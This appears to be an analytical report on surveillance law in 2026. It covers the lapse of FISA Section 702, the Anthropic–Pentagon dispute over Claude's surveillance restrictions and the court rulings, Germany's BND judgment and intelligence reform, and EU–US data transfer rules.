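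Party leaders did not reach a deal in the extra time. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reported that seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal. President Trump had also chosen Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official with no obvious qualifications for the job, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for the law then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June, as the House prepared to take up another extension, CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* warned that the uproar over Pulte could doom it. The law's expiry clause repealed it the next day.

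Collection did not stop, because the court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law's transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, where Goitein works, calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service points out that the rules also still protect providers from lawsuits and let the court compel them to cooperate, though some commentators thought providers might now refuse. In 2008 the same court held that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

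The United States has repealed a major surveillance law, but the surveillance has not yet stopped, and nobody can measure the harm from the lapse. After March the government would generally need a court order for each target, though it might still look for another way to continue the surveillance. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose, find other ways to collect on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would probably face a court challenge, because Congress passed FISA to put this kind of collection under judicial supervision.

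Pressure to restore the law returned in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked the outgoing Congress to renew it before the new one took office. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly. He expected Congress to pass "a very different 702" if it waited until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

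Himes was probably right, and his opponents wanted to wait for the same reason. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. On 12 November the EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress not to add the renewal to the defence bill at the last minute. By early December Congress had still not restored the law. It was considering H.R. 8035, which would extend Section 702 unchanged, and S. 3893, which would add a warrant rule and narrow the range of companies that must hand over data.

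### What the official figures show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If repeal ever took full effect, the government would have to file nearly a thousand applications a day, even at one per target per year. It would have no case for many targets, such as a businessman who dines with ministers and may know a great deal about their government but is not its agent.

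The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell 94 percent between 2022 and 2025, from 119,383 to 7,413. In 2024, when Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law, the total was 5,518. The intelligence director's report says the number "slightly increased" in 2025, but it rose 34 percent. The 2025 total works out to about 20 searches a day, so the number of applications alone would not make a warrant rule unworkable.

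None of these figures is a count of the Americans whose messages the agencies hold. The number of targets is a poor guide to that count, because one target may write to nobody in the United States and another to hundreds of people. A low number of searches is also a poor guide, because the agencies can run few searches on a large collection.

The government told NPR that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary the president receives each morning, relies on information collected under Section 702. If this is accurate, analysts constantly draw on the programme to inform the president, and ending collection completely would weaken the brief.

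An item based on an intercepted email, a satellite photograph and a diplomat's cable may count the same as one based on the email alone, so 60 percent of the brief would not necessarily disappear without the intercepts. Outsiders cannot check the count or judge whether the items mattered. The figure also describes collection from foreigners, which a warrant rule for searches would not affect.

### Ending collection and requiring a warrant

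The debate over Section 702 involves two separate limits, though supporters and opponents often argue as if there were only one. The strategic argument applies mainly to a limit on collecting foreigners' messages from American providers. If the United States stopped this collection, it would learn less about China and Russia, and neither country has offered to stop its own interception in return, so the limit would be one-sided in the way the argument describes. Domestic benefits could still justify the limit despite this loss, as in the earlier payoff example of a practice that hurts its own user. European governments and courts have also objected to the programme for their own reasons.

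Under a warrant rule, the agency would lose very little of this information. It could still target the Chinese official, search the store by his email address, and read everything he and the engineer had written to each other. It would need a warrant only to search by her name. China would gain almost nothing, because the rule protects only Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that users outside the United States would be as exposed as before.

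Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, made a serious reply in December 2023, when he told the Senate that a warrant rule would amount in practice to a ban. Agents investigating foreign plots inside the United States would either lack the evidence for a warrant or get one too late. Suppose soldiers raid a terrorist hideout abroad and find an American phone number on a scrap of paper. A search of the stored communications could show within minutes whether the number's owner has been writing to a known bomb-maker. But the number alone is not probable cause, so agents could not run that search under a strict warrant rule.

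The amendment to require a warrant, which failed in 2024, would have made exceptions for emergencies, searches done with the person's consent, and tracing known malicious software. These exceptions address much of the complaint about delay. They would help less in the case of the agent with the scrap of paper, who does not know there is an emergency until he has searched. A warrant rule would therefore probably make the FBI miss or delay some discoveries. Americans already accept the same drawback when they require the police to get a warrant to read a suspect's letters.

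The fall in searches since 2022 suggests that limiting them does only modest harm to intelligence work. The FBI cut them by 95 percent, and the officials who wrote to Congress in November asked for Section 702 to be restored but did not ask for a return to the old volume of searches. According to Baratta, they warned that delay would put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad. Their warning was about losing collection, which could not happen before March. The fall in searches is only weak evidence, however, because the public cannot know what the missing searches would have found.

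Some of the missed discoveries would involve rivals, because foreign spies recruit Americans. China can catch citizens who spy for a foreign power more easily than the United States can, because it reads its citizens' mail without restriction, while the United States needs evidence first. But this advantage comes from the whole system of American civil liberties, and requiring a warrant for some 7,400 searches a year would add little to it. The United States would have to watch its own citizens as China does to remove that advantage.

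### Chinese and Russian law

China is the usual example of a rival without limits on spying. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 15 lets intelligence agencies use technical surveillance after "strict approval procedures", but it does not name a court that must approve it. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a citizen has no realistic way to enforce this requirement against a security ministry.

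Both countries have forced companies to assist with surveillance, the United States through directives under Section 702. But a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an order. Chinese agencies also publish no yearly count of targets or searches, and their powers do not expire if legislators fail to agree on renewing them.

Russia's interception system, SORM, requires telephone and internet companies to install devices that give the Federal Security Service direct access to their networks. Amendments made in 2016 also require the companies to store the content of communications for up to six months. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* that the system violated the right to private life. Russian law generally requires a judge to authorise an interception, but officers did not have to show the company the authorisation, and the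 equipment let them intercept communications without the company's knowledge. The court thought this made abuse especially likely. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022.

On paper, Russia already had the kind of court-order rule American reformers want, and it gave Russians little protection. This undermines the argument that the United States should wait for its rivals to adopt similar laws. A rival could pass such a law without changing its practices, and the United States could not verify what the rival's security service did afterwards. More importantly, the lack of warrant protection in China and Russia mainly hurts their own citizens. Requiring Chinese police to get a warrant before reading a Chinese citizen's messages would not make Americans safer from Chinese spies.

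For the same reason, a warrant rule is useless as a bargaining chip. It doesn't reduce American spying on China, so China has no reason to concede anything in return. The United States could in principle offer to stop collecting on foreigners as part of a deal, but the lapse of June 2026 was a poor way to make that offer. American legislators were bargaining with each other, and Chinese officials could read in the newspapers that the collection continued.

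### Anthropic and the Defense Department

While Congress argued about searches, the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) disagreed over a limit that Congress had never enacted. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history in detail, partly from the two sides' emails.

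In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that lawmakers had not anticipated this when they wrote existing law. He also wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

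The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

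The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Much of the surveillance dispute is about the word "lawful". American law permits a good deal of what most people would call mass surveillance, so the department's clause rules out fewer abuses than it seems to. MLex (2026) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, in a brief supporting Anthropic, told the court that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it from companies. The groups that campaign for a warrant under Section 702 also want Congress to stop such purchases. An agency that buys the location records of millions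 of phones may not have the staff to study them all, but a capable AI system could do it cheaply, without any change in the law.

The department's argument about control has some merit. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the armed forces operate. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly work that way. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. But this is a reason to hire another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, and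 does not explain why the company should also lose its civilian customers in government.

Trump and Hegseth complained in their posts that a company wanted to dictate to the military, and neither mentioned China, Russia or any other rival. Anthropic's case for its surveillance limit did not depend on what rivals do either. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The argument that such limits put the United States at a disadvantage to its rivals would have been weak here, since the company already allowed Claude's use against foreign targets and a refusal to help watch Americans gives China no obvious advantage. That argument applies more directly to autonomous weapons, which an enemy could use against American troops.

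As a business, Anthropic did face the problem of one-sided limits, because its competitors did not share its restrictions. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the court order describes. Whatever the quality of those safeguards, the department could get AI elsewhere, so Anthropic's refusal hurt the company badly but restricted the government very little. A statute would bind every agency, whichever company supplied its AI.

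### The two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

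Lin gave particular weight to the department's own conduct. In a memo of 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that could disable Claude during a war. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about new contract language, saying "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work, and news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the NSA had begun deploying it.

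The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on 25 September, under a broader procurement law of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down during military operations.

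The two courts also judged the technical risk differently. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The appeals court replied that the department will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training. Both descriptions are accurate. Nothing in the evidence before Lin supports the danger Michael described, of a company switching off its software in the middle of a battle. The risk that a future version might refuse some tasks is more plausible, but the department tests each version before using it.

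On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

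Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the ruling survives, few suppliers are likely to insist on a ban on mass domestic surveillance, so Americans who want such a ban will have to get it from Congress.

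## Germany's limits on spying on foreigners

German law protects foreigners in other countries from the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, whether or not their own governments protect Germans in return. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in 2020. In 2013, the German government had tried to obtain a limit that would have bound both Germany and the United States.

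### The no-spying talks of 2013 and 2014

After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had spied in Germany, a German delegation flew to Washington on 5 August 2013 to seek an agreement between the NSA and the BND, according to DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go*. A week later, with a federal election six weeks away, Ronald Pofalla, the minister in charge of Chancellor Angela Merkel's office, said the United States "has offered its agreement to a no-spy treaty", according to The Local's *Merkel 'deceived' public on No-Spy treaty* (2015). Merkel said only that the Americans were prepared to negotiate.

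*The Americans Lied to Us* (Leyendecker and Mascolo, 2014) reports that it was said in Berlin that August that the two sides had already agreed orally on "no mutual espionage, no industrial spying and no infringements of national laws". Government documents that German journalists later obtained describe the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, only as seeming "willing, without making a concrete promise" to discuss the idea.

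DW reported that the proposal puzzled American officials from the start and that talks between the two countries' intelligence chiefs that autumn made no progress. By January 2014 insiders expected no binding promises from Washington, Sherwin (2014) reported in *No-spy agreement fails*. In February Germany's foreign ministry still wanted the talks to continue. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, President Obama promised to stop tapping Merkel's telephone but would promise nothing more, and the Germans called off the talks.

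Washington probably refused in large part because an agreement with Germany would have led other allies to ask for one too. *German official doubtful on binding no-spy deal* (2014) reported Obama's statement that February that there was no country with which the United States had "a no-spy agreement". The terms also favoured Germany. The ban on industrial spying would have changed little for the United States, whose agencies already worked under one. Obeying German law would have restricted them much more, since the NSA had good reasons to watch some people in Germany. Three of the four pilots in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg. In return, Germany could offer to stop spying on the United States, but that spying probably did the Americans little harm.

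The alliance did not solve this problem, and in one way it weakened Germany's position, because Germany could not risk ending a partnership that gave it warnings of terrorist attacks. If the United States broke a promise, Germany could hardly respond by spying on it on the same scale. Germany also had no good way to check whether a promise was being kept, since it had learned what the NSA was doing only from Snowden's leaks.

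### The judgment of May 2020

The BND was itself intercepting foreigners' communications in bulk. In 2016 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed the first law authorizing this practice. The law left many of the underlying legal problems unresolved, according to the American legal site Lawfare, and Christian Schaller, a researcher in Berlin, predicted that it would end up before the Constitutional Court.

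Under the 2016 law the BND tapped cables and networks and sorted the traffic with search terms. Some terms described the content of a message, but most were identifiers such as telephone numbers, so the BND could follow a particular person without having to suspect them of anything. It had to filter out and delete messages involving Germans or people in Germany, but could read everyone else's. It could also keep traffic data, the records of who contacted whom and when, for six months.

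Most of the people who challenged the law were journalists reporting on human rights abuses in conflict zones and authoritarian states. The court ruled in their favour on 19 May 2020. The official summary, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), explains why. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, says that basic rights bind all German state authority, and it does not limit this duty to German territory. The Basic Law reserves some rights for Germans, but it grants privacy of telecommunications and press freedom to everyone. A Kenyan reporter in Nairobi can therefore invoke both against the BND.

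The judges rejected the objection that this would interfere with other countries' sovereignty, because a rule that restrains German agencies takes no power from foreign governments. They also rejected the argument that intelligence work should be exempt because it is political. Their reasoning does not depend on reciprocity, so a Russian citizen in Moscow has this protection even though Russian agencies do not extend it to Germans.

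The protection need not be equally strong everywhere, according to the headnotes to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020). The court accepted that a state has few ways other than surveillance to learn what is happening abroad, and that its government needs such information to hold its own in international politics. It let the BND keep intercepting communications in bulk without suspicion, and targeting individual foreigners, provided that a new law set proper limits.

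The law had to limit how much data the BND collected and from which regions, because the Basic Law does not allow "global and sweeping surveillance". The law also had to define the purposes of each kind of surveillance and the reasons for targeting a particular person. To spy on the confidential communications of journalists or lawyers, the BND needed a stronger justification than that the information might be useful. Analysts had to stop analyzing a communication as soon as they came across details from the core of someone's private life.

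The rules on sharing data were even stricter. If the BND searched foreign traffic and learned that a man in Istanbul was sending explosives to Hamburg, it could tell the German government about the danger. It could give his name to the police only if the evidence was as specific and the danger as serious as German law required for bugging a private home. If the BND had collected the material only to inform government policy, it generally could not give it to the police at all.

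Germany's limits also affected foreign agencies, but only insofar as they wanted German data. Before passing on data, the BND had to satisfy itself that the recipient would respect human rights and data protection. An agency that wanted the BND to run its search terms had to explain them and give substantial assurances about how it would treat the results.

The court also required review by two kinds of independent body. One, with powers like a court's, had to make binding decisions on the main steps, some of them in advance. The other had to be able to check any part of the process on its own initiative. This review had to make up for the fact that most people never learn that a foreign service has read their messages, and so cannot sue.

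The old provisions stayed in force until the end of 2021, so the BND could keep intercepting communications while the Bundestag wrote new ones.

### The law passed in response

In December 2020 the cabinet approved a bill to amend the BND Act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2020) lists the sections the court had found unconstitutional and presents the bill as a way to correct them. The Bundestag passed it in March 2021, and the new rules took effect in January 2022.

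The law acknowledged that the BND's work restricts foreigners' rights and set out purposes for it. It also created the Independent Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat), with a court-like body to approve surveillance and an administrative one to inspect it. It limited bulk interception to 30 percent of the transmission capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, a very generous cap because the BND could never process so much data.

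A later ruling, on 8 October 2024, led to further changes. The Federal Constitutional Court objected to a provision on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries, and the Bundestag had until the end of 2026 to fix it. By then, the government wanted to do much more than fix that provision.

### The reform of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed the intelligence reform by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. All the votes in favour came from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, according to the roll call in the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The right-wing AfD and the Left voted against, and nearly all the Greens abstained.

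The largest change for the BND is that it may now act on what it learns. Rath (2026) wrote in *BND und Verfassungsschutz* that it may disable the computers of state hackers who attack Germany. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reported that the cabinet's August version required the Control Council's approval and a defined level of threat, both for this and for sabotage of weapons facilities. n-tv's *BND soll künftig auch im Ausland zuschlagen dürfen* (2026) reported that the BND could commit sabotage only in a state of defence, the Basic Law's term for an armed attack on Germany.

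A ministry draft from July shows how the government first designed these powers. Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, examined it in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026) for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that had helped bring the 2020 case. As he describes it, the draft allowed the BND to act only against a foreign power, and only after establishing that that power was endangering especially important interests through sustained and planned action. The BND's president then had to order the type and extent of the measures. These measures could not deliberately target anyone's life or health, though the draft did not rule out accidental deaths.

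A separate clause covered counterattacks on computers, or "hackbacks". To avert an imminent danger, the BND could delete or alter data, redirect traffic, or shut down the system the danger came from. Schantz points out that attackers often work through other people's machines. If Russian hackers route an attack through a hospital in a third country, a German counterattack could shut down the hospital. Another clause seemed to let an AI system, on its own, decide that an attack was under way and respond by deleting data or redirecting traffic. Schantz calls this irresponsible, mainly because it is so hard to find out who is behind an attack.

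The domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), gained even more powers. It is allowed to sabotage weapons and explosives, feed false information to suspects and, with prior approval, secretly enter homes, according to *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), from the legal news service beck-aktuell. The government said stronger oversight would balance the new powers, with the Control Council reviewing both services and parliament gaining more control.

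After the Bundestag's vote, the bill still had to go to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, and then be signed by the Federal President and published before it could take effect.

### The case from Russia and from dependence on allies

Ministers relied heavily on the threat from Russia to make their case. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said foreign powers "disguise sabotage as an accident, espionage as business and propaganda as opinion". The government cited a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport and plots to attack German arms executives. Martin Jäger, the BND's president, said in October that "Russia is waging a shadow war against us". He saw no sign of a large-scale Russian attack on NATO but thought minor military action possible, especially in the Baltic states. He also expected more Russian interference in Germany (Niemeyer 2026,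 *BND-Chef*).

The other argument was that Germany had too often relied on its partners for its security, as Warken said at the first reading in September (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the bill would turn the services into "real secret services" and full partners in the fight against terrorism. beck-aktuell reports that in recent years Germany needed decisive tips from foreign services, including American ones, to prevent several planned terrorist attacks, partly because its own services lacked certain powers.

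This is good evidence that Germany depends on its allies, but weak evidence of how much security it loses by protecting foreigners' privacy. The account includes no plot that German agencies missed because of the 2020 judgment. American agencies would probably still find more plots than German ones if both worked under identical laws, because they have far larger budgets and American companies carry much of the world's communications. The dependence also makes Germany's limits look less harmful to its security than they are. If the BND does not read a suspect's messages, Germany may still get a warning because the NSA read them, partly under the surveillance law that Congress let lapse in June.

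Russian behaviour explains the bill's provision for counterattacks better than the rest of the bill. An intelligence service that has found the server behind an attack on German hospitals has an obvious reason to switch it off. It is less obvious why the same threat requires weaker rules on lawyers' confidentiality or data sharing.

### What opponents and lawyers replied

Most objections in parliament concerned powers inside Germany. The AfD's Gottfried Curio warned of the "poison of the informer state", and the Left's Clara Bünger warned of a new secret police. Yet the AfD had introduced its own motion to strengthen the BND's operational capabilities. The Greens' Konstantin von Notz said the BND should be able to do things that the law did not yet allow, but he attacked Dobrindt's plans for spying at home. His essay *BND und BfV* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2026) calls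 the reform necessary but excessive. Foreigners abroad cannot vote in German elections, and few members of the Bundestag put these foreigners' privacy first.

Alexander Wolf, an AfD member, told the Bundestag that the court's 2020 judgment had "castrated" the foreign intelligence service (BND), according to the transcript in Bundestäglich's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). This greatly exaggerates the judgment's effect, since the court let the BND keep intercepting foreign communications in bulk without suspicion. His colleague Christian Wirth said in the same debate that every expert at the parliamentary hearing had found large parts of the bill unconstitutional.

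Twenty-eight civil rights and lawyers' organisations had asked members of parliament to vote against the bill, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform* (2026). Buchheim and Harnisch's *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (2026), which discusses the services' new powers to use AI, argues that the bill treats a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" that releases the government from established legal requirements. It also says the BfV needs stricter control than the BND.

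Other lawyers were less alarmed about action abroad. In *Keine „Lizenz zum Töten“*, Meiertöns (2026) argues that Article 26 of the Basic Law, which forbids acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations, already rules out many of the measures critics feared, including assassinations. In *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, Benamor (2026) agrees that the bill abandons the model of a service that only gathers information. But he sees a different constitutional basis for the BND's foreign work, because Germany's ability to conduct foreign policy depends on that work.

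The most serious objection comes from the 2020 judgment, which allowed bulk interception without suspicion partly because the BND could do so little with the results. The court called such interception an exceptional power for an authority "that itself has no operational powers". Schantz concludes that a service cannot gain the power to act and still keep the wide surveillance powers it received on that condition.

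The government could point out that, elsewhere in its summary, the court says the BND has no operational powers "in principle", which might leave room for narrow exceptions. It could also point out that the new measures are aimed at foreign states, which cannot claim the privacy rights that an individual can. Even so, Schantz probably has the better argument on hackbacks, because they rely on the BND's own surveillance and can easily damage the computers of people uninvolved in the attack.

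### What survived of the 2020 judgment

The Bundestag cannot override the judgment with an ordinary law. Removing foreigners' protection would require at least amending the Basic Law, which takes two-thirds of the Bundestag (420 votes) and two-thirds of the Bundesrat. The whole judgment therefore still binds the government, and the dispute is about whether the new rules comply with it. The table compares the judgment's main requirements with the July draft, which the government and the Bundestag later amended.

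| Requirement of 2020 | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Basic rights protect foreigners abroad | Leaves this in place |
| Law must limit the volume of interception | Lowers the cap from 30 to 15 percent of network capacity |
| Bulk interception only by a service without operational powers | Gives the BND operational powers |
| Strict conditions on sharing data | Lets the BND pass unfiltered raw data to the armed forces and foreign services |
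| Special protection for journalists and lawyers | Keeps some protection, but without court-like approval in advance |
| Independent review of surveillance | Keeps the Control Council, but removes the federal data protection commissioner's role |

Schantz thinks the lower cap has no practical effect. The cap is a percentage of network capacity rather than actual traffic, so if a network runs at a third of its capacity, 15 percent of that capacity is 45 percent of its traffic.

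The draft also created an emergency status for times when war or a state of tension seemed imminent. The government could declare it with the consent of a simple majority of the parliamentary committee that oversees the services, and would not have to publish the decision. Protections for lawyers and journalists would then no longer apply. Schantz finds no basis for the status in the Basic Law and warns that it could last a long time when a rival prefers sabotage to open war.

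In November, Germany gave up an older limit, which had confined the BND to collecting information. The threat from Russia was one of the main reasons, so the strategic argument was correct to that extent. Foreigners' basic right to privacy survived the same pressure, probably because it rests on the constitution and a court enforces it. This legal protection also means that Germany cannot use the right in bargaining, since no chancellor can offer Moscow or Washington its suspension, or threaten to suspend it if they refuse to make a similar promise.

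The reform will probably end up before the same court. A quarter of the Bundestag's members, 158 of 630, can ask it to review a law. The AfD has 150 seats, and the Greens and the Left have 149 between them, so neither the AfD alone nor those two parties together could bring the case. A state government could, and so could people directly affected by the law, like the journalists who brought the case that led to the 2020 judgment.

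## How European data law reached American agencies

In 2013 Germany asked the United States for a promise not to spy on it and did not get one. In 2022, without signing a treaty on espionage, the United States adopted written limits on its surveillance of foreigners and gave Europeans a way to complain about breaches. The pressure came from European Union privacy law, which restricts what companies may do with personal data. This case is the best candidate for a counterexample to the strategic argument, because a rule the EU made for itself changed the rules for American agencies. But the United States is an ally of most EU members, and new rules do not always change what agencies do.

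### The condition on exporting data

EU law generally lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data stay protected there. The simplest way to meet this condition is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a country's protection is good enough. Companies can then send data to that country without further permission. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires protection "essentially equivalent" to what EU law guarantees, according to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

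That standard covers the foreign government as well as the company. A hospital in Vienna may store patient records with an American cloud provider that promises to keep them confidential, but that promise offers little protection if an American agency can order the provider to hand them over.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, relied on this point in 2013 when he complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. His complaint drew on Edward Snowden's leaks, and the case reached the Court of Justice. In October 2015, in Schrems I, the court struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that had allowed data transfers to the United States since 2000. It objected to laws that gave authorities general access to the content of communications, and to the lack of any legal remedy for Europeans.

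The Commission and the American government replaced Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. The court struck down Privacy Shield too, in its Schrems II judgment of July 2020. It held that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), by the American law firm WilmerHale, attributes both judgments to the same failure to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

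The judgments had no direct effect on the NSA, but they threatened American companies. Many kept sending data under standard contracts approved by the European Commission, though Schrems II required them to check whether the destination country's laws made those contracts ineffective. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for its transfers to the United States and ordered it to suspend them within five months. A new arrangement for transfers took effect in July, before that deadline.

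Lost trade has the same effect as the harm at home in the earlier payoff example. If the loss is large enough, a state is better off limiting its spying even while the other side keeps spying. The EU could therefore put pressure on Washington without offering to limit spying by European agencies in return.

### What the United States changed

The Biden administration responded to Schrems II with *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which also renewed the ban on commercial espionage. Before an agency intercepts communications, the intelligence community must now determine that the interception is necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority. Officials must consider less intrusive sources, such as diplomats or public records, and prefer them where feasible. The interception must also be proportionate, meaning that its importance must justify the intrusion on privacy. These tests protect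 people "regardless of their nationality or wherever they might reside".

The order's limits leave the agencies a lot of discretion. It lists twelve legitimate objectives, one of which is to understand a foreign government's intentions to protect the security of the United States and its allies. Suppose the NSA wants to read a French official's emails before a summit on sanctions against Russia. It should first consider whether American diplomats could find out what it needs by talking to him. But the order doesn't require interception to be the only available source, and it lets the intelligence agencies and the departments they belong to decide without a judge's prior approval.

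Agencies may still collect data in bulk, meaning in large quantities and without search terms, if they cannot reasonably get the information by targeting particular people. They may use bulk data for six purposes, including protection against terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks.

Some of these limits predated the order. Obama's 2014 directive had already restricted the use of bulk data to six similar purposes and told agencies to apply many of the same rules to foreigners' personal information as to Americans'. In Schrems II, the Court of Justice found that directive inadequate, partly because it gave foreigners no rights they could enforce. The clearest effect of European law was therefore to add a system of redress to limits the United States had already placed on itself.

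Suppose a woman in Lyon suspects that the NSA has read her messages unlawfully. She complains to the French data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The officer examines the classified files and can order a remedy, such as deleting her data. If she isn't satisfied with the result, she can apply to the new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. Three judges review the case, and a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, argues for her interests.

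The court tells the woman only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which, and it does not confirm or deny that anyone was watching her. The court is part of the executive branch, and the Attorney General appoints its judges. They may not hold any other government post while they serve, and the Attorney General can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty.

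### A condition for the Europeans

The United States set its own condition by opening the complaint system only to people whose data came from a "qualifying state". To designate a country as one, the Attorney General must find that its laws require appropriate safeguards when its agencies handle Americans' data transferred there, that the country allows or will allow commercial data transfers to the United States, and that the designation serves American interests. The Attorney General can revoke the designation if any of these stops being true.

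The US and the EU made their decisions depend on each other, so neither had to commit without the other. The Attorney General signed the designation of the EU on 30 June 2023, but it would take effect only when the European Commission adopted its adequacy decision, according to the US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Designations of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, and Norway* (2023). The Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies international data rules, explained that the Commission could issue its final decision only after the US had made the designation. The Commission issued it on 10 July, creating the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

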